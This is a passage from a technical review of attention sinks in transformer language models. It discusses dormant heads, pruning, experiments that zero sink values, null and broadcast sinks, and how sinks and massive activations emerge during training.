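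The trained head attended to the character before the trigger when it had to copy. Otherwise it attended mostly to the opening marker, which had the shortest value vector. When Guo and colleagues removed the attention block, the model's predictions after ordinary characters were as good as before, but its predictions after triggers became worse than random guesses. The head was therefore useful only where it did not attend to the sink.

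Guo and colleagues found a similar switch in Llama 2 7B, in head 25 of layer 16 (both counted from 0). This head attends mostly to the sink on Wikipedia text, but to other tokens on computer code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero clearly increased the prediction loss on code but hardly changed it on Wikipedia. They show the size of the increase only in a plot. The attention maps come from three randomly chosen samples of each kind of text.

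The opening marker's key and value in head 25 are identical in both kinds of text, so the marker cannot cause the switch. In code, the queries and keys of some other tokens presumably match strongly enough to score higher than the marker.

Two other heads in the same layer also switch between active and dormant, but in less obvious ways. Head 28 is more active on Wikipedia than on code, the reverse of head 25. Head 20 is dormant on some inputs and active on others, with no visible difference between the two sources. The effect of code therefore varies by head, and whether a head is dormant depends on its function.

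### How many heads a model can do without

A dormant head should be safe to remove on the inputs where it is dormant. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in 14 Llama, OLMo and Qwen models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. For each input, they used a score to select heads, set their outputs to zero, and checked how many they could remove before accuracy fell by more than 1%.

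They compared six scores:

- the average attention to the first token
- how concentrated the attention is, measured by its entropy
- the length of the first token's value
- the average length of all values
- the length of the head's output at the last token
- the average length of the head's output over all tokens

They also divided each score by its average over the heads in the same layer, which gave 12 scores in total. The table shows results for six models and the average over all 14:

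| Model | Heads removed, chosen by attention to the first token | Heads removed, chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The average of 12.2% is somewhat optimistic because it uses the best of the 11 other scores for each model. But the average length of a head's output, relative to the other heads in its layer, was the best score in 8 of the 14 models and among the top three in 13. The length of the first token's value vector was not the best in any of them.

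This result makes sense because the output length depends on both the attention weights and all the values. We can't infer much about the output from attention to the first token unless the sink's value is short, and a short value matters only if the head attends to it. We can also use the output length to identify heads that spread their attention over several tokens with short values.

In Llama 3.1 8B, scores unrelated to first-token attention mostly selected different heads from those that attend most strongly to the first token. Each score selected about 10% of the heads. For each unrelated score, fewer than 19% of the selected heads were also among the 10% with the most attention to the first token, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The overlap may be low because nearly all heads in this type of model have a sink, so selecting the top tenth separates heads with very high attention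 weights on the first token from heads with slightly lower ones. Differences in value length may affect the output more.

Results from the OLMo 2 models challenge the link between first-token sinks and dormancy more strongly. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to lower the threshold for attention to the first token to 0.077 to select 15% of the heads in OLMo 2 7B Instruct on MMLU. Most heads therefore gave that token very little attention, yet the researchers could remove almost 20% of heads when they chose them by the length of their output vectors. Owen and colleagues had also found no massive activations in OLMo 2 7B. Heads can apparently be dormant without a strong first-token sink, although some may attend to a sink later in the text.

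Most heads that count as having a sink are still needed. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads exceed the threshold of 0.3 for average attention to the first token, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove only 17% of the heads in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. A head with an average of 0.3 can still give most of its attention to other tokens. Even a head with a much higher average can be active at a few positions that matter, and removing many heads at once can have a large combined effect even if each one's output is small.

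Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose which heads to remove separately for each input, so these percentages do not describe a fixed set of useless heads. A head removed as dormant on one question could be kept for the next. Permanently removing head 25 from Llama 2 7B, for example, would save computation on Wikipedia text but damage predictions on code. In Gemma 7B, removing just one head in the first layer caused such an extreme loss that Mudarisov and colleagues kept it for their main comparison.

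### Why a model would want such heads

Researchers have offered two main reasons. The older one is the no-op explanation that Clark and colleagues proposed for BERT's separators. On this account, a head often has nothing useful to add, and attending to a sink with a near-zero value lets it write almost nothing. The switching heads in Llama 2 7B fit this explanation well.

Fesser and colleagues tested the idea in a small model with one attention head and random vectors as inputs. The head had to output zero for about half of the inputs and reproduce the others, so a head that always output zero could not solve the task. The head could in principle have produced the zeros by making ordinary value vectors cancel, but in every run it learned to use a sink with a value vector close to zero.

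In a related version of the task, the first token was available as a sink and did not count toward the training loss. Tokens that needed no update gave it 99.3% of their attention, while the others gave it 1.2%, compared with 3.1% under an even split. After multiplication by the output matrix, the sink's value vector had an average length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens. When Fesser and colleagues required only partial suppression in the original task, the sink was weaker. These results show that a task requiring no update on some inputs can produce both the sink and its near-zero value.

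Barbero and colleagues proposed a second reason in 2025, which is that sinks protect against over-mixing. Attention blends information from many tokens into each one. Too much blending over many layers makes the tokens' vectors too similar, and the model loses distinctions it needs. A sink with a short value vector takes attention weight away from the other tokens, which reduces the blending.

A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and each of three attention blocks adds the same vector to both. This added vector also has length 1 and is perpendicular to the original two. The cosine between the tokens rises from 0 to 9/10. If a sink with zero value takes 90% of the attention, each block adds a vector of length 0.1 instead, and the cosine rises to only 0.09/1.09, or about 0.08.

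The harm in this example depends on normalization. Fesser and colleagues point out that adding the same vector to every token does not change the differences between tokens. But RMSNorm then rescales each vector to a fixed length, so those differences become a smaller part of what the next block receives.

Cancedda's text-generation experiments offer indirect support. In Llama 2 13B, filters that disrupted the sink by removing dark directions from the residual stream often made the model repeat itself. Cancedda considers this consistent with heads copying too much from earlier tokens when they have no sink. A filter that removed other directions but preserved the sink left the text coherent. However, in the published examples, removing random directions also led to repetition, so repetition may be a general sign of damage. It also does not directly measure whether the tokens' vectors have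 become too similar.

The two explanations are compatible. A head may have nothing useful to add, and adding something anyway may blur the other tokens' information. This makes them hard to separate by experiment. If researchers force a dormant head to attend to ordinary tokens and the model's predictions get worse, either explanation would account for the result.

The character model and Fesser and colleagues' no-op model each have only one attention layer, so blending cannot build up across layers, but both still form sinks. Protection against over-mixing is therefore not necessary for a sink to form. It could still make sinks more useful in models with dozens of layers, where small unwanted contributions from many heads accumulate in the residual stream.

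## Whether the sink token's remaining value matters

A sink token's value vector is usually small but not exactly zero, and researchers disagree about what the remaining value does. It may do nothing useful, in which case the model could lose it without harm. It may add a constant to the head's output at every position, or cancel part of what the other tokens contribute. In some heads it might even carry information. The most direct test is to change the value vector while keeping the massive activations, the key and the attention weights fixed.

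Suppose a head gives the sink a weight of $a$, and $\bar v$ is the average of the other tokens' values, weighted by their shares of the remaining attention. The head's output is then

$$o = a\,v_s + (1-a)\,\bar v$$

Setting the sink's value to zero removes $a\,v_s$ and leaves $(1-a)\,\bar v$. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* treats the factor $1-a$ as a gate that controls how much the head writes. If $\ell_s$ is the sink's score and $L$ is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other scores, then

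$$1 - a = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\ell_s - L}}$$

This gate works perfectly if the sink's value is zero. If it isn't, the head still adds $a\,v_s$ when the gate is nearly closed.

### Zeroing the value in trained models

The same paper tests whether trained models need this remaining value. In Qwen3 8B and 14B, the researchers let the model fill its cache of keys and values, then set the first token's value to zero. Removing the value from the start could have prevented the massive activations from forming, because the first token attends to itself. Removing it later may make the test milder, however, because the original value had already affected the tokens processed before the change.

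In one version they zeroed the value in all heads. In the other they did so only in heads whose average attention to the first token exceeded 0.75. The table shows the average over nine benchmarks and five of the individual scores:

| Benchmark | 8B, intact | 8B, all heads | 8B, strong sinks only | 14B, intact | 14B, all heads | 14B, strong sinks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine | 70.4 | 64.1 | 70.4 | 66.9 | 65.9 | 67.1 |
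| MMLU (many subjects) | 75.4 | 50.3 | 75.5 | 79.1 | 74.7 | 79.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 75.0 | 61.0 | 76.3 | 78.8 | 75.8 | 79.8 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 86.7 | 76.5 | 86.9 | 89.3 | 87.3 | 89.4 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 87.6 | 87.6 | 87.9 | 82.4 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 79.3 | 76.2 | 79.2 | 41.9 | 46.7 | 41.9 |

The paper calls the loss from zeroing all heads negligible, but the 8B model's average score fell by more than 6 points and its MMLU score fell by 25. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. The drop erased half of the model's lead over guessing. The 14B model's average fell by only 1 point, partly because its BBH score oddly rose by almost 5 points. Without BBH, the average would have fallen by 1.8 points.

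Zeroing the first token's value only in the heads with strong sinks left both averages almost unchanged. Individual scores moved by up to 1.4 points in either direction, which looks like noise. This is good evidence that performance on these benchmarks doesn't depend on the first token's value in the heads that attend to it most. How far this applies to the whole model depends on how many heads passed the 0.75 threshold.

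The damage in the 8B model therefore seems to come from the remaining heads. Some have weaker sinks, and a sink that receives less attention can have a longer value vector even when the head writes little. Others are in the first six layers, where the first token does not yet have massive activations. Qwen3 models normally read text without an opening marker, so in those layers the first token's value still represents an ordinary word. Losing one word at the start of a long prompt seems unlikely to lower the MMLU score by 25 points, but the test doesn't separate the early layers from later heads with weaker sinks. It is also unclear why the MMLU score fell so much while the GSM8K score did not change.

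### Training a model with an empty sink

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, tested whether a model can learn to use a sink whose value is always zero. They used diffusion language models, which start from a text of mask tokens and fill in the words over several steps. Tokens in these models attend in both directions. The sink is often a mask token, and it moves as the model fills in the text.

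In two such models, LLaDA and Dream, sinks had moderately shorter value vectors than other tokens. In LLaDA, the average length was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens, a ratio of 31%. In Dream, the averages were 3.15 and 7.79, a ratio of 40%.

To keep the sink in one place, Zhang and colleagues added a token that could attend only to itself but that all other tokens could attend to. They converted the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 into a diffusion model by training it on 30 billion tokens of web text. In one version, they forced the extra token's value to zero in every layer:

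| Benchmark | No extra token | Extra token, learned value | Extra token, zero value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 44.7 | 55.5 | 55.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 27.1 | 32.2 | 32.9 |
| RACE | 31.3 | 33.8 | 32.9 |
| HellaSwag | 35.2 | 48.9 | 48.8 |
| PIQA | 55.3 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| Average | 38.7 | 46.8 | 46.9 |

The extra token raised the average by about 8 points with either kind of value. A sink can therefore be useful without contributing anything to the output, at least in a small model that learned to work with it. The comparison does not show that a short value is the critical factor, as Zhang and colleagues conclude, because they did not test an extra token whose value was forced to be long.

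The result also doesn't show that zeroing the existing sink's value in a trained model is harmless. During training, a model that needs a constant can learn to produce it elsewhere, for example in a feed-forward block. If researchers zero the value after training, the later layers have already been trained to work with its contribution.

### A nearly constant addition

Sun, Chen and colleagues examined what the sinks contribute in Llama 2 7B. They split the attention output at position $k$ into the part that comes from the set $C$ of tokens with massive activations and the part that comes from all the others:

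$$o_k = \sum_{j \in C} a_{kj} v_j + \sum_{j \notin C} a_{kj} v_j$$

For the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", $C$ contained the word "Summer" and the first period. The first sum was nearly the same at every position. They repeated the analysis in layers 3, 15 and 30 with four other prompts, and within each layer the sum was also very similar across prompts. They describe this sum as an implicit bias because the architecture has no parameter for it.

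This is expected, because sink tokens have almost the same normalized vector in every text, and so almost the same values. Only the attention weights can vary much. If a sink's weight varies between 0.90 and 0.95, its contribution changes by about 5%.

The formula for a head's output can be rearranged to show the constant directly:

$$o = v_s + (1-a)\,(\bar v - v_s)$$

When the head puts all its attention on the sink, it outputs $v_s$. As its attention to other tokens grows, the output moves from $v_s$ toward $\bar v$. In heads that switch between dormant and active, the constant contribution from $v_s$ is therefore strongest when the head is dormant.

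The decomposition shows that the sinks' contribution hardly varies, but it doesn't show that the model needs that contribution, because a vector that was always close to zero would look just as constant. Sun, Chen and colleagues show the contributions as images of vectors, so measuring their effect on predictions requires experiments that change the sinks' value vectors.

### A counterweight to the other values

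In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone (2026) multiplied the first token's value vector in Llama 3.1 8B by a factor between 0 and 1. They did this in layers 2 to 30, where the model has attention sinks, and measured perplexity on 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens each. Perplexity rose steadily as the factor decreased, but they show the size of the increase only in a plot.

The massive activations were probably intact in this test. Strong sinks in this model begin in the third layer, so the layer range presumably counts from 0 and starts after the step-up block. Shrinking the first token's value also changes what that token receives from itself, but later attention blocks add little compared with the massive activations, so the token's key should hardly change.

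Cunningham and Cirone attribute the loss to the direction of the sink's value. The first token's value had an average cosine of about −0.2 with the values of other tokens, which had an average cosine of about 0.2 with each other. Mudarisov and colleagues found similar negative cosines in five models and explained them in a similar way. In Cunningham and Cirone's explanation, the sink cancels some of what many small attention weights add along the direction that the other tokens' values share.

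They also derived how the length of a head's output depends on the sink's attention weight. If $\kappa$ is the length of $\bar v$ and $\gamma$ is the dot product of $v_s$ and $\bar v$, then

$$\lVert o\rVert^2 = a^2\lVert v_s\rVert^2 + 2a(1-a)\gamma + (1-a)^2\kappa^2$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ are roughly constant within most heads, so the formula fits the measured lengths well. With a negative $\gamma$, the output is shortest at

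$$a^* = \frac{\kappa^2-\gamma}{\kappa^2 - 2\gamma + \lVert v_s\rVert^2}$$

which is always below 1. A head therefore writes least when it leaves some attention on other tokens, because their values and the sink's partly cancel.

As an example, suppose that ordinary values have length 1 and an average cosine of 0.2, and that attention is spread over many of them. Then $\kappa^2$ is 0.2. If the sink's value has length 0.1 and a cosine of −0.2 with each of the others, $\gamma$ is −0.02, and the output is shortest at $a^* = 0.22/0.25$, or 88%. The table compares the output with what the same head would write if the sink's value were zero:

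| Attention to the sink | Output length, sink value of length 0.1 | Output length, zero value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.206 | 0.224 |
| 70% | 0.120 | 0.134 |
| 80% | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| 88% | 0.080 | 0.054 |
| 100% | 0.100 | 0 |

In this example, the sink's value shortens the output modestly, and only when the sink receives less than 80% of the attention. Above 80%, a sink with a zero value would give a shorter output. So if the opposing value is useful in heads with very strong sinks, it must be because it changes the output's direction. At 88%, it cancels almost three quarters of the component along $\bar v$, even though it makes the whole output longer.

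Cunningham and Cirone illustrate the change of direction with one head. They drew a cone around the average of the ordinary values, wide enough to contain 90% of them. With the sink intact, the head's shortest outputs lay outside the cone. After they set the sink's value to zero, these outputs moved inside. This shift is mostly arithmetic, since a weighted average of vectors inside such a cone also lies inside it. The cone comparison shows how the sink's value affects the output, but only the perplexity test shows that the model depends on that value.

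The perplexity test doesn't distinguish a counterweight from a constant bias either, because it shrinks all of $v_s$. If later layers depended on a constant in any direction, removing it would also raise perplexity. A more specific test would remove only the component of $v_s$ that opposes $\bar v$.

Another of their measurements favours the bias explanation. They projected each token's weighted value onto the combined output of all heads in the layer and divided by that output's squared length:

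$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot a_{ij} f(x_j)}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2}$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value after the output matrix, as before. These contributions add up to 1 over all tokens and heads, and a token that opposes the output has a negative one. In their smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, the first token received 63% of the attention and made 24% of the contribution. For the 8B model, the figures were 71% and 14%. (The paper gives identical figures for the 3B model, so one of the rows may be a copying error.)

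Both contributions are positive, so the first token's values reinforce the attention block's output on average over layers and positions, even though they tend to oppose the other values within a head. This could happen if the constants from different heads point in similar directions and add up, while the ordinary contributions partly cancel.

### Do the zeroing results conflict?

In the most comparable tests from two papers, reducing the sink token's value across all heads harmed the model. Zeroing it lowered the average score of Qwen3 8B by 6 points, and shrinking it in 29 layers raised perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B. The papers appear to conflict because one reports that zeroing the value is harmless, but that result comes from zeroing it only in heads with strong sinks, which Cunningham and Cirone did not test separately.

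The measures also differ. Perplexity changes with any shift in the probability of the next word, while a benchmark score changes only when an answer goes from right to wrong or the reverse. A small loss could therefore raise perplexity without changing the nine benchmark scores. Running the strong-sink version on Llama and measuring perplexity would settle much of the question.

The models differ in two further ways. Llama texts normally begin with a marker, whereas Qwen3 texts often begin with an ordinary word. Cunningham and Cirone found that Qwen3 8B relies on several sinks. Zeroing only the first token's value leaves the others in place, which could reduce the damage.

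A separate experiment in their paper seems to show far greater damage. They ranked tokens by attention weight, set the values of the top-ranked ones to zero in every layer, and found that models collapsed immediately if sinks were among them. But this also zeroes values in the layers before the step-up block, where the first token's own value helps create its massive activations. The collapse may come from losing those activations, so the experiment doesn't cleanly test whether the sink's remaining value matters.

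The diffusion model shows that a model can learn to do without a sink value. This is consistent with the other results, which come from experiments on models that had learned to have one. Together, the results suggest that the heads with the strongest sinks can do without the value, but not all heads can.

### Null sinks and broadcast sinks

Fesser and colleagues distinguish heads with broadcast sinks, whose value vectors have ordinary length, from heads with null sinks, whose value vectors are close to zero. The attention maps of the two can look identical.

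One of the two measurements in their diagnosis is the length of the sink's value vector relative to the other value vectors in the head. In one set of image models, they counted a sink as null if this ratio was at most 0.2 and as broadcast if it was at least 0.5. The average sinks in LLaDA and Dream, with ratios of 0.31 and 0.40, would fall between these thresholds.

The other measurement is the stable rank of the head's outputs. If the matrix $U$ has one row for each position's output, its stable rank is

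$$\mathrm{sr}(U) = \frac{\lVert U\rVert_F^2}{\lVert U\rVert_2^2}$$

The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries divided by the square of its largest singular value. It is 1 if all rows are multiples of one vector, and 32 if the matrix has 32 perpendicular rows of equal length. A broadcast head has a stable rank near 1 because the sink's value dominates every row. Stable rank alone isn't enough to identify a broadcast head, since a head that adds a tiny constant everywhere would also score 1.

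To check the diagnosis, Fesser and colleagues changed the sinks in their two small models, one trained to leave some tokens unchanged and the other to broadcast a selected token. The table gives the mean squared error on each task after the change. For the broadcast task, it shows changes to the second layer:

| Change to the sink | Error, null task | Error, broadcast task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 |
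| Set its value to zero | 0.019 | 3.07 |
| Use the sink's value from another input | 0.019 | 1.95 |
| Use an ordinary token's value from another input | 0.500 | 2.01 |
| Remove attention to it and rescale the rest | 0.144 | 2.27 |

The null sink's value could be set to zero without harm, but the head still needed a token to attend to. Replacing the value with an ordinary one did great damage because the heavy attention weights added it to every token that should have stayed unchanged. We learn little from swapping in another input's sink value, since the model's sink was a dedicated token that was the same in every input.

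In the broadcast task, that swap raised the error to 1.95 because the model now broadcast the wrong token. Measured against the answer for the other input's token, the error fell from 1.91 to 0.23, so the sink's value was carrying the message. The same swap in the first layer had little effect, although removing that layer's sink value was even more damaging, which shows that a sink can be necessary even when its value isn't the content that reaches the output.

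### From image models to language models

The evidence that both kinds occur in large trained models comes from vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Fesser and colleagues repeated the changes in these models and measured how much the final patch vectors moved. Replacing a null sink's value with zero, the head's average sink value, or a sink value from another image had little effect. Inserting an ordinary value or removing attention to the sink disrupted the patch vectors much more.

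Zeroing the values of broadcast sinks, or removing attention to them, had a strong effect. Replacing the value with the head's average sink value, or with one from another image, had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary value. So the vector these heads broadcast is largely the same for every image. It is closer to the constant bias of Sun, Chen and colleagues than to the message in the artificial task.

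Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with gated attention, which lets a model scale down a head's output directly. It averaged 0.00 null sinks and 3.80 broadcast sinks per image, compared with 0.25 and 0.09 in a model without gates. This suggests that a gate can replace a null sink but not a broadcast sink. The evidence is weaker for the decrease in null sinks than for the increase in broadcast sinks, because the model without gates had almost no null sinks under a stricter definition of a sink. Each figure comes from a single trained model.

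When every text given to a language model begins with the same marker, the marker's value vector in each head is the same for every text, so it cannot carry information about the text. The marker adds this fixed vector to the head's output, scaled by an attention weight that can depend on the text.

A period or line break in the middle of a text can hold information about the words before it. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* notes this as a limit of treating every sink as empty. But if the token also has massive activations, normalization removes almost everything that distinguishes it from other sink tokens, so its value vector can carry very little of that information. A sink is therefore most likely to carry information about the preceding words if it comes after the first token and has no massive activations.

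The tests for null and constant sinks transfer more easily. The zeroing experiments on Qwen3 and Llama make the first change in the table, and their results would fit a model in which most strong sinks are null and some other heads add a useful constant. Replacing each sink value with its average over many texts would test whether those heads add a constant. If zeroing the value hurt performance but averaging it did not, the value would matter as a constant. The opening marker's value is the same in every text, so averaging leaves it unchanged, and only zeroing it or changing its direction can test whether the model needs it.

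## How attention, values and activations change together during training

A trained model already has heavy attention, near-zero values and massive activations, so studying it reveals little about which came first. Guo and colleagues tracked all three during training, first in models small enough to analyse mathematically and then in saved versions of OLMo 7B. They concluded that heavy attention and small values strengthen each other, and that massive activations follow when the optimizer is Adam, the standard choice for language models.

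### The Bigram-Backcopy task

The smallest of these models is the one-layer character model whose single head switches between copying and attending to the opening marker. Guo and colleagues call its task Bigram-Backcopy. The vocabulary has 64 characters. After 61 of them, the task draws the next character at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current character and are taken from the works of Shakespeare. The three most frequent characters trigger copying. After a trigger, the next character repeats the one before the trigger, so "ht" is followed by "h".

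A feed-forward block can learn the first rule, which depends only on the current character, but the second rule depends on an earlier character and so requires attention. Once the feed-forward block predicts the right probabilities after ordinary characters, any value the head adds that favours some characters over others makes those predictions worse. Softmax still forces the head to attend to something, so it works best when it attends to a token whose value leaves the predictions unchanged.

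The model learned both rules almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps. Attention to the marker began to rise as the copying improved. It kept rising long after the model had nearly solved the task, while the marker's value vector kept shrinking.

### What the theorem proves

To explain this continued change, Guo and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which only the sink's scores and value can change. They assumed that the feed-forward block already predicts ordinary characters perfectly and that the head has learned to copy after triggers. The values of ordinary tokens are fixed, and each one raises the score of its own character only. The model has no normalization, and every context contains the same number of each character.

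Suppose the current character is $v$, which is not a trigger, and $p_{vk}$ is the true probability that $k$ comes next. The head gives the sink a score of $\alpha$ and each of the $n$ other tokens a score of zero, so $\alpha$ is the logit gap. If $\beta$ is the sink's value and $\bar v$ is the average of the others, the model's score for character $k$ is

$$\log p_{vk} + a\,\beta_k + (1-a)\,\bar v_k, \qquad a = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+n}$$

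The first term alone would give perfect predictions. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so the head leaves these predictions unchanged exactly when $a\beta_k + (1-a)\bar v_k$ is the same for every $k$.

The first part of the theorem keeps the sink's value fixed, with all its entries equal. The only error then comes from the ordinary tokens. For large $\alpha$, it is about $n e^{-\alpha}\bar v$. The prediction loss grows with the square of a small error, so it is proportional to $e^{-2\alpha}$. Gradient descent changes $\alpha$ in proportion to the slope of the loss:

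$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \propto e^{-2\alpha} \quad\Rightarrow\quad e^{2\alpha} \propto t \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log t + \text{a bounded term}$$

The logit gap keeps growing throughout training, but more and more slowly. Training ten times as long adds 1.15 to it. Guo and colleagues describe this result as a small value vector reinforcing the sink. However, the proof requires only that the vector's entries be equal, which makes it harmless whatever its length.

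The second part keeps $\alpha$ fixed and lets the value change. The value converges to

$$\beta_k = c - n e^{-\alpha}\,\bar v_k$$

where $c$ is a constant. Training preserves the average of the value's entries, because shifting them all equally doesn't affect the loss. If the entries start as independent random numbers and $\alpha$ is large, only their average survives, and the vector ends up about $1/\sqrt{64}$, or one eighth, as long as it began.

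The term $-n e^{-\alpha}\bar v_k$ exactly cancels what the ordinary tokens add. When the sink receives 90% of the attention, this term is 0.11 times the average ordinary value, in the opposite direction. This is consistent with measurements by two groups, who found negative cosines between sink values and ordinary values in Llama models. However, the simplified model has only one layer, and its values act directly on the predictions.

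Together, the two parts suggest a feedback loop, which Guo and colleagues call mutual reinforcement. When the sink's value is harmless, more attention to it reduces the loss. The gradient on the value is proportional to the attention weight $a$, so more attention removes the harmful part of the value faster. But each proof holds one of the two quantities fixed, so the theorem doesn't show that training both at once will produce a strong sink.

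A model can reach the lowest possible loss without an attention sink. The third part of the theorem shows that the loss is at its minimum for any $\alpha$, as long as all non-trigger characters share it and the value has the form above. Even with $\alpha = 0$, when the sink gets no more attention than any other token, a value of $c - n\bar v_k$ would cancel the other tokens' values. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that models trained on the task tend to reach a large $\alpha$.

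The assumption of identical contexts probably explains the gap between the theorem and the trained models. In real sequences, $\bar v$ depends on the preceding characters, so one fixed value cannot always cancel it. A large $\alpha$ works for all contexts because it shrinks the contribution of the ordinary tokens, whatever they are.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a stronger result for a similar task, in which the model must output the average of the past tokens when it reaches a trigger and zero everywhere else. For its error to approach zero, a single-layer softmax model has to give the opening marker an attention weight arbitrarily close to 1 at every non-trigger position. The result for models with several layers is much weaker, requiring only that at least one layer have a sink at some non-trigger position. Most large language models have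 far more sinks than this.

### How well the small models fit

In the one-layer model, the logit gap grew roughly logarithmically between steps 1,000 and 10,000. It then grew faster before levelling off around step 100,000, which the theorem does not predict. An exact match would be surprising, because the theorem describes ordinary gradient descent and this model was trained with Adam.

The near-zero value also depends on details of the model. Guo and colleagues trained a version of the simplified model in which the feed-forward part could still learn. The sink's value converged to zero only when they multiplied it by an additional trainable matrix. Without this matrix, the value became a sizable bias, presumably because the feed-forward part could learn to compensate for it.

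The sink's location depends on the input format. When Guo and colleagues removed the opening marker from the task, the first character did not become a sink, but triggers and delimiters seemed to. The first character's value must remain useful for copying, since a trigger may follow it. The simplified model assumes that the triggers' values are zero, which would make them suitable as sinks. In large models, however, almost any token becomes a sink when it comes first.

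### Replacing softmax with ReLU

The feedback loop should disappear if a head can output zero without a sink. Guo and colleagues tested this by replacing softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU weights don't have to sum to one, so a head can output zero when every token's score is zero or less.

The ReLU model learned both rules within 200 steps. Its attention scores for the marker did not grow, and the marker's value vector did not shrink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* reports that ReLU attention also removed the sink in its task, without reducing accuracy. These comparisons kept the data and task the same, so they are strong evidence that the constraint on the attention weights causes the sink in small models.

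### Why Adam produces very long vectors

The one-layer model had a sink with a small value vector, but neither it nor the two-layer models developed an unusually long residual vector at the marker. The long vector first appeared when Guo and colleagues added a third feed-forward block to a two-layer model, and it also appeared in full three-layer models.

In the smallest model with such a vector, setting the first layer's output to zero returned the marker's vector to an ordinary length, along with its value vector in the next attention block. The sink in that block also disappeared, so the block depended on something the first layer wrote. The test can't show that the length itself mattered, because removing a whole layer also changes the direction of the marker's vector and affects every other token.

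Another comparison suggests that sinks can form without very long vectors. When Guo and colleagues trained the three-layer model with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler optimizer, instead of Adam, the sinks remained but the very long vectors did not appear. The long vectors were also absent with ReLU attention and Adam. In these models, long vectors required both softmax attention and Adam, whereas sinks required only softmax attention.

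Guo and colleagues propose an explanation based on normalization. Suppose the marker's residual vector is $m\eta + \varepsilon$, where $\eta$ is the direction that gives its key a high score and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. Both have length 1, and the cosine between them is $\rho$. After normalization, the score is proportional to

$$f(m) = \frac{m+\rho}{\sqrt{m^2+2\rho m+1}}, \qquad f'(m) = \frac{1-\rho^2}{(m^2+2\rho m+1)^{3/2}} \approx \frac{1-\rho^2}{m^3}$$

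Increasing $m$ always raises the score, but the gain soon becomes tiny. With a small $\rho$, the score reaches about 99.5% of its maximum at $m = 10$ and 99.995% at $m = 100$. The slope falls by a factor of about 1,000 between those two points.

SGD takes steps proportional to the gradient, so $m$ almost stops growing when the gradient is tiny. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so even a tiny gradient produces steps of nearly constant size if its sign never changes. As a result, $m$ grows linearly with time. In the three-layer model trained with Adam, the length of the marker's vector also grew linearly. A simulation of $m$ alone reproduced the difference between the optimizers, although it used an upper bound on the gradient in place of the gradient itself.

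On this account, a massive activation is much larger than the attention mechanism needs. Training first makes it large enough to be useful, then keeps enlarging it for almost no benefit.

### The same quantities in OLMo 7B

OLMo 7B's developers published checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. Guo and colleagues examined layer 24 at checkpoints up to step 449,000, again using the two sentences about summer and winter.

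Attention to the two sinks, the first token and the period, rose quickly at the start of training and then stayed between 90% and 100% of the total. The value vectors of all tokens shrank at first, but those of the sinks shrank much further, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The logit gap grew over the same steps. The first token's residual vector grew linearly in length throughout training. The patterns were similar on 128 short Wikipedia passages, except that the second sink's value vectors did not shrink far below those of other tokens.

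They compared four predictions with the simplified model, the small trained models and OLMo:

| Prediction | Theory | Small models | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap grows with the logarithm of time | Consistent | Consistent | Inconclusive |
| Sink value keeps shrinking | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Sink's residual vector grows linearly | Inconclusive | Consistent | Consistent |
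| Different queries give the sink nearly the same score | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |

OLMo's logit gap appeared to grow roughly logarithmically between steps 10,000 and 100,000, but that range includes only a few checkpoints. The checkpoint at step 150,000 was so unusual that it was replaced with an average of its neighbours.

These observations are consistent with mutual reinforcement but do not prove it. Guo and colleagues did not intervene in OLMo's training, so a third change could have caused both the high attention and the small values. Attention was also already high when much of the shrinkage in values took place, which supports an effect of attention on values more clearly than the reverse.

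### From attention sinks to gradient sinks

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) argue in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that, during training, an attention sink concentrates gradients on one token, and that massive activations grow in response because they weaken those gradients. Most explanations instead treat massive activations as a cause of attention sinks. Both accounts could be right. When a trained model reads a text, the massive activations come first and shape the sink token's key, but attention to the sink could still have shaped the weights that produce those activations over thousands of training steps.

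Gradients travel backward through the same attention weights that carry values forward. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's weighted sum of values at position $i$. The sink's value enters that sum with weight $a_{is}$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_s} = \sum_{i \ge s} a_{is}\, g_i$$

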